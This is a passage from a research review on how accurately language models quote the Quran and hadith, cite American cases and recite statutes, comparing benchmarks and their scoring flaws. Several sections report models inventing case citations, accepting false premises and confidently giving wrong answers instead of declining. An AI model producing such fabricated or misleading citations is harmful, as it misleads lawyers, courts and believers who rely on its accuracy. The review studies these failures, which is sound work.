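All six models quoted hadiths less accurately than verses. Mubarak and colleagues attribute this to the size and variety of the hadith collections. The Quran has 6,236 verses, whereas the competition's reference file held 34,662 hadiths from the six collections that Sunni Muslims consider most reliable. Two collections may report the same saying in different words, and both versions can be authentic. A model can mix them, much as the models in the Bible test mixed translations. If a quotation differs from one version, a checker must look for another version that matches it.

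This variety also makes it unclear how strict a checker should be. HUMAIN accepted any hadith whose words appeared as an unbroken passage in a reference text, because people often quote only part of a hadith. The annotation rules treated incomplete hadiths as errors, but this method still classified 85% of hadiths correctly on the development set, compared with 75% for looser matching. In the final test it scored 77%, while BurhanAI and TCE both scored 87%.

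ElKoumy and colleagues argue that verses are harder to check than hadiths, because a single changed word or vowel makes a verse wrong. They found more mistakes on verses than on hadiths during development. But on the final test, their program judged 91.21% of verses and 86.63% of hadiths correctly. Those percentages fit 35 mistakes on 398 verses and 23 on 172 hadiths, so verses accounted for more of the mistakes only because there were more of them.

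On the correction subtask, by contrast, HUMAIN scored higher on hadiths (75.74%) than on verses (62.21%). This may be only because more of the wrong hadiths were invented, which made "uncorrectable" the right answer. A separate baseline for each text would show whether this is the reason, but the organizers gave only a combined one.

### The 2026 edition

The second edition of IslamicEval also checks the details around a quotation. IslamicEval 2026's *When a model quotes scripture, is it telling the truth?* divides citations into four types of fragment:

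- an ayah, or verse
- a matn, the text of a hadith
- an isnad, the chain of people who passed the hadith on
- a claimed source, such as a sura and verse number or the name of a collection

Participants have to find these fragments, judge them, and correct the wrong verses and hadiths. A new subtask is to decide whether a citation is relevant to the question.

The edition thus partly covers misattribution, which the 2025 rules left out. Under the rules for *subtask 2*, the isnad and the claimed source count only if the quoted text is correct. The organizers' example is an answer that attributes an altered verse to al-Zumar 38 (39:38). Because the wording is wrong, the reference is not scored, whether or not it points to the verse that was altered. This rule avoids the problem of choosing a correct reference for an invented verse, but the score will not show how often models combine a misquotation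 with a wrong reference.

Experts can usually agree on whether a verse has the right words, but its relevance to a question may be harder to score. In a separate task in 2025, programs had to find passages in the Quran and one hadith collection that answer a question. The best program scored 0.34 for mean average precision, which is 1 when all the right passages come first. Three specialists judged whether each passage answered the question, and they often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.28 for the Quran and 0.24 for hadith, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

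The 2026 edition also limits participants to models with at most 13 billion parameters, which excludes the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that TCE used to find quotations in 2025. Small models may still do well. In a related competition, reported in *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (2026), a fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 reached an F1 of 93% at detecting false answers about Islam. However, that task involved judging whole answers, and detecting a wrong date or ruling does not necessarily require knowledge of a verse's exact wording.

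*Call for Participation* (Magdy, 2026) gives August 1, 2026 as the deadline for final entries. The organizers do not appear to have published the results yet.

### Recognizing verses and hadiths

*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 newer models, mostly in early 2026, on 2,013 multiple-choice questions about the Quran and 4,000 about hadith. It also included questions on Islamic law, which are less relevant to quotation.

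About half of the Quran questions give a sura and verse number and ask for the text. The wrong options include a very similar verse from elsewhere in the Quran and a verse two places away in the same sura. The last option is "No verse at this position", which is correct when the verse number is too high. It would be the correct answer for 108:5, for example, because sura 108 has only three verses. Most of the other Quran questions give a verse and ask for its sura.

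| Model | Verse from its number | Sura from the verse | All Quran questions | All hadith questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5 | 98.9% | 96.6% | 98.0% | 88.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.0% | 96.0% | 94.6% | 90.8% |
| Fanar-Sadiq | 93.2% | 95.7% | 94.4% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 71.1% | 71.3% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 41.5% | 78.5% | 60.1% | 71.1% |
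| ALLaM-7B | 31.2% | 54.9% | 43.2% | 70.9% |

Guessing would score 25%. DeepSeek v3.2 recognized the sura of most verses but usually could not match a number to its verse, while the strongest models could do both. Knowing a text and knowing its canonical reference are therefore partly separate skills.

ALLaM was barely better than chance at matching numbers to verses, although 84% of the verses it quoted in IslamicEval were correct. The tests may have used different versions of the model, but the tasks also differ greatly. In IslamicEval, ALLaM could choose verses it had memorized well, and the annotators ignored the numbers. The multiple-choice test used preselected verses, mainly ones that resemble other verses. When ChatGPT was free to choose verses in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Field of Tahfiz*, a study of its use as an aid to memorizing the Quran, it wrote practice questions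 mostly about shorter ones and still made some errors. A model that usually quotes correctly in its own answers therefore can't necessarily produce any verse on request.

The hadith questions test more than wording. Some ask which of the six collections a hadith comes from, with the chain of narrators removed because it might reveal the answer. Others ask for a missing word or the chapter to which the hadith belongs. Most models scored lowest on questions about authenticity, which ask whether scholars would grade a report as authentic, good, weak or fabricated. Gemini 3 Flash got 83% of these right and GPT-5 got 76%. A model can quote a weak hadith perfectly and still mislead a reader who assumes it is reliable. These scores may overstate the models' ability, because the "fabricated" hadiths were lines from Arabic poems, and a forgery that imitates the usual style of hadith would be harder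 to spot.

A live leaderboard continues the test. According to *Ansari* (2026), the Islamic assistant of that name, which searches trusted texts before answering, led with 99.5% on the Quran and 95.8% on hadith, compared with 99.2% and 93.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. Scores on the Quran questions are now too close to 100% to distinguish the best models. These questions also test only whether a model can recognize the right text, written without vowel marks, among four options.

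*Benchmarking Generative AI on Quranic Knowledge*, an earlier test, made models name the verse themselves. Fanar-1-9B, a small Arabic model from Qatar, identified the right verse 15.6% of the time. A search program that compares meanings had the right verse among its top five results for 45.1% of the questions, and for 57% when the verses were familiar. These results are not directly comparable with Fanar's, because the program had five attempts at each question. Its mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 point for a right verse in first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on, was 0.341. The right verse therefore came first for at most 34.1% of the questions.

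### Two conflicting tests of recall

Two studies tested whether models can write out the Quran's text, and their results seem to contradict each other. Alghifari, Kartiwi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM hallucinations in Quranic content*, asked various models to generate verses. Most small open models reproduced the verses exactly less than 1% of the time, and the best commercial model did so 69% of the time. Small models exceeded 95% when they had a tool for looking up verses in a database.

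Maragha (2026), in *Evaluating an AI Model's Qur'anic Recall and Citation*, had ChatGPT-5 complete verses in Arabic and in Sahih International, an English translation. The model scored 100% in both languages after spelling was normalized. When asked to name the reference for a given text, it scored 97% in Arabic and 100% in English.

| | Alghifari and colleagues | Maragha |
|---|---|---|
| Models | small open models and commercial ones | ChatGPT-5 |
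| Task | generate a verse | complete a verse, or name its reference |
| Scoring | exact match | accuracy after normalizing spelling |
| Result | below 1% for most small models, up to 69% for the best | 97% to 100% |

Differences between models can explain much of the gap. On the multiple-choice test, which used the same questions and scoring for every model, GPT-5 got 98% of the Quran questions right and GPT-4o got 71%. If the best commercial model in the first study was closer to GPT-4o than to GPT-5, it would not be surprising that it scored 69% while ChatGPT-5 scored nearly 100%.

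The small models' failures are also mostly real. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B got only 5% and 7% of their verses right in IslamicEval, where they could choose the verses and leave out vowel marks. More lenient scoring would probably have raised the results that were below 1%, but not by much.

Whether scoring counts vowel marks could greatly affect the results of the strongest models. Alghifari and colleagues list incorrect vowel marks among the errors they want to prevent. A fully marked verse can easily have 60 vowel marks. A model that gets every letter right and each mark right 99.5% of the time would get all 60 marks right in only 74% of such verses (0.995⁶⁰). Normalization that removes the marks would give the same output a perfect score and hide the kind of vowel error that changes the meaning of Quran 9:3.

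The prompts also differed. A request to complete a verse gives the model the opening words, whereas a request for a verse by number requires it to find the right place first. DeepSeek's results show that this can matter a lot for some models, though GPT-5 did about equally well in both directions.

Finally, ChatGPT-5 may not have relied on memory alone. Maragha concludes that chatbots can recall the Quran accurately "when grounded", which usually means with access to a source text. If ChatGPT-5 could search the web or had the text in its prompt, its perfect scores should be compared with the 95% that small models reached with a database, and the 69% remains the better estimate of how accurately a commercial model could recite from memory at that time.

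## Case citations produced from memory

American case law is far larger than the Bible or the Quran, and most of it has few readers. The volume and page numbers in a citation are also arbitrary. *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the same-sex marriage case, is cited as 576 U.S. 644, and a model can't infer those numbers from the subject of the case. It can therefore remember the rest of the case and still get the citation wrong.

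Published error rates for models working from memory run from about 1% to nearly 90%. Much of the gap comes from differences in what researchers asked the models to do. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, gave models the names of real cases and asked questions about them. Liu and colleagues had models draft legal documents and choose which cases to cite. Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, described a legal problem and asked for the cases that a particular court had cited in deciding it.

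### Questions about cases drawn at random

Dahl and colleagues drew 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals below it, and the district courts, where most federal cases begin. They spread the sample over years and regions, so it contains many cases that few lawyers would recognize. They asked 14 kinds of question about these cases, making more than 800,000 queries by their count. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2, and the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. All four date from 2023, so the results do not cover newer models.

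For nine kinds of question, existing databases held the answer, so a program could compare it with the model's. The prompts included three worked examples. GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time, GPT-3.5 69%, PaLM 2 72% and Llama 2 88%. These averages combine very different kinds of question, and GPT-4's error rate varied among them.

| What the prompt asked | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
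|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a real case? (All were.) | 18% | 13% | 5% |
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45% | 50% | not asked |
| Quote any passage from the opinion | 85% | 64% | 74% |
| Name any case that the opinion cites | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| When did the Court overrule it? | 73% | not asked | not asked |
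| Do these two cases agree? | 45% | not asked | not asked |

The zero hallucination rate for naming the Supreme Court was easy to achieve, because the prompt gave the citation and "U.S." appears only in citations to that court. When asked whether the court affirmed or reversed, GPT-4 did about as well as random guessing.

In the citation row, GPT-4 appears to do best on the most obscure courts because the paper counts an abstention as a non-hallucination, and GPT-4 abstained much more often on cases from lower courts. The share of correct citations is 100% minus the error and abstention rates.

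| Model and court | Wrong | Declined | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Supreme Court | 68.9% | 17.5% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4, courts of appeals | 46.8% | 52.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4, district courts | 27.0% | 72.9% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3.5, Supreme Court | 64.1% | 0.2% | 35.7% |
| GPT-3.5, courts of appeals | 92.0% | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| GPT-3.5, district courts | 94.2% | 5.4% | 0.4% |

Neither model could supply district court citations. GPT-3.5 nearly always gave a false one, while GPT-4 usually declined, which is much safer for the user. GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 on Supreme Court cases only when the prompt included the worked examples. Without them, both models were right about 28% of the time.

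GPT-4's quotations were worse still. At every level, with or without worked examples, at least 99.8% of its answers were errors or abstentions, so it almost never produced a passage that the scoring program could find in the opinion. This success rate is suspiciously low, because a sample of 5,000 Supreme Court cases almost certainly includes some with famous lines that GPT-4 could recite. The program may have rejected some good quotations, even though it was meant to allow approximate matches.

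Models made fewer errors on well-known cases, as with Bible verses. Dahl and colleagues ranked Supreme Court cases by their importance in the network of later citations, and for every model except Llama 2 the error rate dropped sharply above the 90th percentile. The models did best on the Warren Court of 1953 to 1969 and worst on the Court's oldest and newest decisions. New decisions have had less time to collect citations and commentary, which may explain why the models did worse on them.

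Geography mattered less, as average error rates for the courts of appeals ranged only from about 68% to 76%. The models did comparatively well on the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth, which includes California. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, although lawyers generally consider it the most influential of these courts.

### Checking a model against itself

No database had ready answers for the other five kinds of question, such as those about a case's facts or its holding (the legal rule it stands for). The team therefore took 100 cases per court and asked each model the same question twice, with some randomness switched on. GPT-4 then judged whether the two answers contradicted each other, which would mean at least one was false.

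By this test, GPT-4 hallucinated the holdings of at least 60% of the Supreme Court cases and 83% of the appeals cases. GPT-4's judgments of contradiction seem sound. Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs of answers themselves, and their agreement was 0.87 and 0.77 with GPT-4 and 0.79 with each other, where 1 is perfect.

The test misses any error that a model repeats. GPT-4 scored only 8% on questions about what happened to a case after the Supreme Court's decision, because it usually answered that the litigation had ended with that decision. The Court often sends cases back to a lower court, so many of those answers may have been wrong both times.

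Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of the holdings that models had stated in Dahl's study by hand in Westlaw. Only 42 were correct. The contradiction test had passed 115 of the 300, so it missed at least 73 false answers.

### Confidence and false premises

Dahl and colleagues also used repeated questions to measure a model's confidence. They took its answer at temperature 0, sampled ten more with randomness, and counted how many matched the first. Seven matches meant 70% confidence. They used these scores to calculate the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

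| Model | Calibration error | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 5.7 points | 4.9 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.9 points | 5.1 points |
| GPT-4 | 19.0 points | 3.3 points |
| Llama 2 | 42.1 points | 3.5 points |

All four models were overconfident before rescaling. GPT-4 made the fewest errors but had a larger calibration error than GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, so it was more likely to repeat its wrong answers.

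This confidence was more useful for some questions than for others. Without worked examples, PaLM 2 gave the wrong citation for district court cases practically every time, yet its calibration error was only 0.2 points. Its sampled answers hardly ever matched the first one, so its measured confidence was close to zero, as was its accuracy. A program that discarded low-confidence answers would have caught nearly all of these false citations. But when GPT-4 named the justice who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, the calibration error was about 45 points, because it often repeated the same wrong name. There are far more possible page numbers than justices, so a wrong guess at a citation is less likely to come up twice.

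Rescaling adjusts a model's confidence to fit its record on questions with known answers. It brought all four models to about 5 points or less. For Llama 2, however, it did this by lowering every confidence score below 30%, which does little to help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Another test used questions with false premises. The researchers asked what a judge had written in dissent when that judge had not dissented, or in which year the Supreme Court had overruled a case that it never overruled. PaLM 2 answered as if the premise were true 99% of the time, GPT-4 69%, GPT-3.5 52% and Llama 2 only 2%. But Llama 2 often responded with the false claim that the case or the judge did not exist, and the researchers still scored this as a success.

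The team also made up cases, such as *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*, 656 F.3d 262, and asked the models whether they were real. For the courts of appeals, GPT-3.5 accepted 80% of the fakes and over 99% of the real cases, so its "yes" was very weak evidence that a case was real. GPT-4 accepted 3% of the fakes and 76% of the real cases. It could evidently tell many of them apart, though party names like SolarFlare Technologies may have made that easier. Dahl and colleagues attribute GPT-4's result to a bias towards saying no, but that bias alone would have led it to reject real and fake cases about equally often.

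### Citations of the model's own choosing

People who use a chatbot to write a court filing usually describe their situation and ask for a document, rather than giving it a random case and asking for the page number. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of request with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which was the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025.

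The researchers collected court filings that contained AI-generated false citations and worked backwards to the prompts that might have produced them. One of the 92 prompts is a request for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a woman pay court fees. It describes her joint bank account, her home and her civil rights claims, and includes the instruction to "cite relevant cases". The models produced over 8,000 case citations, which the team checked in CourtListener and Westlaw. The paper describes no search tool for this experiment, so the results are best read as a test of memory.

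A citation counted as hallucinated if it led to no real case or to a case with a different name. One model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)", but that volume and page belong to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, an asbestos case. Under this rule, an invented case and a real case cited with one wrong digit in its volume number both count as hallucinated.

The GPT-3.5 models got around 25% of their citations wrong. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. That rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), and it shows that a newer model can get more citations wrong than an older one. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5.1, so its rate should not be applied to the models of December 2026.

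Newer models also cite more cases per document. If each model wrote one document per prompt, the average was about 11 citations. The chance that all 11 are real, assuming independent errors, can be calculated from each rate:

- at 25%, 0.75¹¹ = 4%
- at 1.23%, 0.9877¹¹ = 87%
- at 6.57%, 0.9343¹¹ = 47%

Errors probably cluster in some documents, which would leave more of the others without errors. Still, a small error rate per citation can mean that half of all filings contain an error.

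The choice of cases changed too. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 citations from other cases, so it relied mostly on landmarks. For GPT-4o models, the median was as low as 105. Obscure cases take more work to verify and should be harder to recall, but they don't explain why the error rate went up again, because GPT-4o cited the most obscure cases and had the lowest error rate. Something else must have changed between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, and the experiment does not show what.

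The rates are probably somewhat higher than they would be for legal drafting in general, because each prompt came from a filing in which AI had already produced a false citation. The 92 prompts are also not 92 independent tests, since the two that the paper prints concern the same litigant and the same kind of objection. On the other hand, the rates leave out misquotations and misrepresentations. A real case with the right name counted as correct even if it was irrelevant to the argument.

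### Recovering one court's list

Chen and colleagues turned 1,000 recent American opinions into 23,646 test items and gave them to 21 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without search. In one task, a lawyer describes a client's problem in 60 to 100 words and asks for relevant cases. The correct answer is the list of cases the court cited in the original opinion. In a second task, the prompt gives two to four of those citations and asks for the rest.

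No model scored above 7 out of 100 on either task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on both, with 6.80 and 6.35. Llama 3.1 70B scored 3.82 on the first task, compared with 1.47 for the 8B version. SaulLM-54B, a model specially trained on legal texts, scored 3.77.

These scores are F1, measured against the court's list. Suppose a court cited 20 cases and a model names 10 real, relevant ones, only one of which is on the court's list. Precision is 10%, recall is 5%, and F1 is 6.7%. A model that invented no cases could therefore score close to the best result in the study.

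Such an answer is quite possible because the questions are open-ended. One asks for cases to support a passenger in New Jersey after police searched a car without a warrant. The court's list has more than a dozen cases, including *Terry v. Ohio* (392 U.S. 1), the landmark stop-and-frisk decision, and at least ten from New Jersey's own reports. A good lawyer could argue the point with a different selection. Answers were also limited to 400 tokens (word fragments), enough for perhaps 15 or 20 full citations. A model could not have reproduced the longest lists even if it had memorized them.

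### Is checking easier than recalling?

Models scored much higher on the other three tasks, and Chen and colleagues conclude that models are better at checking a citation than at producing one. That may be true, but the scoring makes these results weak evidence for it.

In one of these tasks, a model has to identify the original case from an anonymous description. Naming the wrong case still earns 2 points out of 5, or 40 out of 100. Of the 21 models, 18 scored between 34 and 44, about what a model would get by naming a wrong case every time. GPT-5-mini scored 74. A DeepSeek model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 53, higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which makes the scores hard to trust as a measure of legal memory.

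Another task gives a paragraph with one citation that may contain an error, such as 972 S.W.2d 485 where 973 S.W.2d 485 is correct. Approving a good citation earns 5 points and missing an error earns 1. If half the paragraphs contain errors, a program that approved everything would score 60. Only SaulLM-54B scored higher, with 76.

In the last task, the model must say whether a lawyer can cite a given case for a given principle. Mistral-7B, a small model, had the highest score, 96. But the prompt can reveal the answer. The published example has a paragraph about a Utah decision, *In the Matter of the Estate of Gordon Warren Womack*, followed by a question about whether the lawyer can cite a Kansas hospital case for the same point. A model with no memory of either case can see that the names differ.

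### The Misleading Answer Rate

Chen and colleagues also wanted to know what models do when they fail. Their Misleading Answer Rate (MAR) is the share of low-scoring answers that still name a case or citation:

MAR = (answers scoring 40 or less that name a case or citation) / (all answers scoring 40 or less)

MAR is the percentage of a model's failed questions on which it named a case instead of declining to answer. It covers the two list tasks and the task of identifying an anonymous case. The rate was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models and 89% for GPT-5-mini.

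The MAR is the share of failed answers that mislead, not the share of all answers. A model that failed only 10 questions in 1,000 and named a wrong case each time would have a MAR of 100%. The rate also doesn't measure how many citations are invented, so the hypothetical list of ten real cases with one match would count as misleading because it scores well below 40.

To find out what lies behind the low scores, reviewers examined a sample of citations that were missing from the courts' lists. They sorted them into four kinds:

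- citations to cases that do not exist or that nobody could verify
- wrong or garbled citations to real cases
- real cases that do not answer the question
- real cases that may well be relevant, although the court did not cite them

The first kind is fabrication, the second is misattribution, the third is a failure of legal research, and the fourth may not be a failure. Chen and colleagues describe the audit but give no counts, so readers cannot tell from their benchmark how often the models invented cases.

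### Telling a model not to guess

The simplest remedy is to tell the model it may decline. For the two list tasks, Chen and colleagues added an instruction that begins "If you are not certain about the exact legal citation, do not guess." They tested it on three small open models, asking each 9,798 questions.

| Model | MAR before | MAR after | Declined after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0% | 62.7% | 37.3% |
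| Qwen3-14B | 89.8% | 69.9% | 30.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 98.3% | 1.7% |

The instruction made two of the models decline about a third of the time and had almost no effect on Mistral. It did not improve the citations, which were almost never right with either prompt. Declining more often could only help because the models produced so few correct citations, so the experiment can't show whether the instruction would also make a stronger model withhold correct ones.

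The scoring also has a problem. Qwen3-14B averaged about 4.4 out of 100 on these two tasks in the main test, where GPT-4o-mini was the judge, but scored 0.1 on the original prompts in this experiment, where Qwen3-32B was the judge. Chen and colleagues warn against comparing absolute rates between the two judges. Differences between scores of 2 and 6 in the main test are therefore hard to interpret. The drop in MAR is more trustworthy because the same judge scored both prompts.

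### One memory, three error rates

Suppose a model has perfectly memorized the citations of 1,000 famous cases and no others. Its score will depend on the test, even though its memory stays the same. If we ask for the citations of randomly chosen cases, of which 1% are famous, it gets 99% wrong. If we ask it to draft a brief, it can cite only cases it has memorized and get none wrong. If we ask for the 20 cases that a certain court cited, it names 10 suitable famous cases, 3 of which are on the list, for an F1 of 20%.

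| | Dahl and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues (list tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the cases | the researchers, at random | the model | the court that decided the case |
| What the score measures | wrong answers per question | false citations per citation written | overlap with the court's list |
| Effect of declining | counts as not wrong | adds no citation to the count | scores zero |
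| A real case that the court did not cite | wrong, when the question asks for a case that the opinion cites | correct | wrong |
| Headline result | 58% to 88% wrong | about 25%, then 1.23%, then 6.57% false | 6.80 out of 100 at best |

Real models do not limit their citations to cases they can recall accurately. For example, when GPT-3.5 drafted documents, it relied mostly on landmark cases and still got about a quarter of its citations wrong. In Dahl's study, it answered 69% of questions about randomly chosen cases incorrectly. The two results may come from different releases of GPT-3.5, but the tasks differed far more.

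In *Zhang v. Chen* (2024), which Law360 Canada describes as the first Canadian case to involve a citation made up by ChatGPT, the court illustrated the risk of using ChatGPT for legal work with hallucination rates of 69% for GPT-3.5 and 88% for Llama 2. These rates came from the first version of Dahl and colleagues' study, released that January, which did not include GPT-4. They measure errors in answers to questions about randomly chosen cases. For a lawyer who asks ChatGPT to find supporting cases, Liu and colleagues' 25% is the better estimate. At that rate, a brief with ten citations would contain two or three false ones.

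## Statute sections and clauses of technical standards

A statute's numbers follow the structure of the text, unlike the volume and page in a case citation, so a reader can find a provision by going down one level at a time. But a model that quotes a statute has to stop at the right level, follow references to other provisions, and use the version that was in force on the relevant date.

### One citation, level by level

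26 U.S.C. § 152(d)(2)(C) is part of the tax code's definition of a dependent. Subsection (d) covers the "qualifying relative", and its paragraph (2) lists the family relationships that count. Subparagraph (C) of that list reads "The father or mother, or an ancestor of either." The neighbouring subparagraphs are similar, with (B) covering brothers, sisters and stepsiblings, and (D) covering a stepfather or stepmother.

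Paragraph (2) also contains the cross-reference "For purposes of paragraph (1)(A)", which refers to § 152(d)(1)(A), in the same subsection. Subsection (c) also has a paragraph (1)(A), so a program that searched the section for "(1)(A)" could retrieve the wrong rule.

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, gave this text to the most capable version of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded GPT-4. They told it that Alice had married Bob's father and asked whether she was related to Bob under § 152(d)(2)(C). GPT-3 correctly identified Alice as Bob's stepmother but answered yes, although stepmothers come under (D). In another question, which it had to answer without the text, it placed brothers and sisters under (A), which covers children, instead of (B).

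The text under a section or clause number can also change. Until the end of 2024, section 574b of the German Civil Code required tenants to object to an eviction notice in writing, with a handwritten signature. Since January 2025, an email has been enough. A model that learned the old text would cite the right section but wrongly say that tenants must sign the objection by hand.

### Reciting a section from its number

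Blair-Stanek and colleagues also asked GPT-3 to recite 530 sections of the US Code, ten from each of 53 titles. It never got one exactly right. Its answers always read like statutes, often with numbered subsections, but many gave the gist of a different section.

To find out whether the section number had any effect, the researchers compared each answer with every section in the same title using BLEU, a score based on the short word sequences that two texts share. The requested section was the closest match in only 8 of 530 cases. On average, it ranked 48% of the way down the list, compared with the 50% expected if GPT-3 had ignored the number.

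GPT-3 did better when given the text of a section and asked to identify it, naming the right title 63% of the time and the right section 13% of the time. In 36 cases it named the right title but was off by one on the section number. It also identified eight of nine well-known tax sections, which fits the pattern seen with famous verses and landmark cases.

Later that year, *LawBench* (Fei, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested 51 models on the same kind of task for Chinese law, asking them to recite an article given its number. GPT-4 scored 15.38 out of 100. Fuzi-Mingcha, a small model trained on Chinese legal texts, scored 25.22, and no model exceeded 30.

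LawBench computes these scores with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest common subsequence, the measure HUMAIN used for Quran verses. Two unrelated articles share many common legal words in the same order, so a model can earn points for reciting the wrong article. GPT-4's score of 15 therefore doesn't mean that it got 15% of the articles right, and it could have recalled almost none correctly.

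Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, made the task harder by requiring the model to recite an article of Chinese law as it stood in a given year. Law students picked provisions whose wording had changed substantially, covering 13 amendment versions from 2000 to 2025. Every model they evaluated did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, and worse on both older and newer ones.

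Fan and colleagues attribute this to the models' training cutoff. That cutoff would be early for two of the models they studied, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out in 2025. Another possible reason is that newly amended articles, like recent court decisions, have had less time to spread across the web.

The researchers also trained a small model to search a collection of 16 Chinese statutes, in which every article is labeled with the dates it was in force. During training, a recitation counted as correct if its ROUGE-L score was at least 0.95. Like HUMAIN's similarity threshold for verses, this threshold accepts small errors, such as "five years" instead of "three years" in a long article.

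### Sections that do not exist

The best models of late 2026 hardly ever invent a statute section. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave 33 models 500 Thai court cases and checked the sections the models cited from memory against a collection of Thai statutes.

| Model | Share of cited sections that do not exist |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 6,157 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 of 4,940 |
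| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 of 3,692 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 14.9% |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | 23.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 53.0% |

About four in five of the invented citations named a law that does not exist. The rest cited a nonexistent section of a real law. A lookup catches both, because a country's statutes form a closed list, like the verses of the Bible. The check left out citations that could not be confirmed or ruled out using the collection, such as those to some ministerial regulations and repealed laws, so it may have missed a few invented ones.

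A model can cite a section that exists but is the wrong one. When the large companies' models answered from memory alone, their citations had an F1 between 0.26 and 0.60 against the sections that the court relied on. These scores probably understate the models' knowledge, because the leading models tend to cite more sections than the court did, and the extra ones often come from the same act. As with Chen and colleagues' lists of cases, a citation can be relevant even if the court did not use it.

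### Finding a subsection in a supplied text

Giving a model the statute removes the need to remember it, but the model still has to find the right line. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *BLT*, tested this with court transcripts, made-up statutes and the US Code. In one task, the model was given one or more sections of the Code and had to return the exact text of one subsection. In another, it had to give the citation for a quoted line. The scoring ignored capitalization and spacing.

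| Maximum prompt length (tokens) | GPT-4o: citation for a given text | GPT-4o: text at a given citation | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: text at a given citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 99% | 91% | 97% |
| 8,000 | 97% | 85% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 96% | 65% | 72% |
| 32,000 | 96% | 48% | 57% |
| 64,000 | 95% | 53% | not tested |
| 128,000 | 79% | 30% | not tested |

GPT-4o was much better at finding the citation for a given text than at finding the text for a given citation. A distinctive phrase may occur only once in a long prompt, whereas the label "(B)" can occur hundreds of times, and only the levels above it identify the right one. To return the text, the model also has to copy a whole provision without an error. Each figure comes from 100 prompts. Both models date from 2024, and the test may have been in their training data, since it had been online for months.

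The researchers then made small changes to the supplied text, such as raising a number by one or replacing "shall" with "may". Most of the wrong answers came from the wrong subsection. But in 1,000 further prompts, GPT-4-turbo returned the original wording 44 times and GPT-4o 10 times. The models had apparently learned the old text and recited it instead of copying the new one. A lawyer who pastes in a newly amended statute could therefore receive the old wording.

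Fine-tuning nearly eliminated these errors on short prompts. GPT-3.5-turbo found the right text in the US Code 52% of the time before training on 9,900 examples and 100% afterwards. It reached at least 98% on all 11 tasks. However, the same program generated the training and test questions, so these results show only that a model can learn this exact exercise. Legal reasoning improved less, with accuracy on questions about whether a tax provision applies to a set of facts rising from 54% to 61%.

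### The right section in the wrong version

For *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote questions, including the tenant's email, whose answers depend on which version of a German statute applies. In some, the law changed after the models' training data ended. In others, the events took place under an older law. In one of these older cases, a police officer ordered a blood test in March 2017 without asking a judge, which was unlawful then but would have been allowed after an amendment that August.

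The table shows how often a model earned full marks for applying the right version. In the retrieval setting, a program read the date in the question, discarded every version not in force on that date, and searched the rest.

| Model | Version needed | Memory only | Web search | Retrieval filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | newer than training data | 13.9% | 16.5% | 74.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | newer than training data | 5.2% | 55.7% | 70.4% |
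| ChatGPT-5.2 | older than current law | 34.5% | 45.1% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | older than current law | 15.0% | 62.8% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | older than current law | 12.4% | 15.0% | 47.8% |

Checking only the final answer would have missed many of these errors. Answering from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of the questions about recent changes, but its reasoning earned full marks on none of the 115. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model can be right by luck.

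The memory-only scores may be too low, because the prompt told the models to rely solely on the legal texts provided, and the researchers provided none in this setting. A model that strictly followed this instruction would have declined every question. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 of 113, while ChatGPT-5.1 declined none of its 115.

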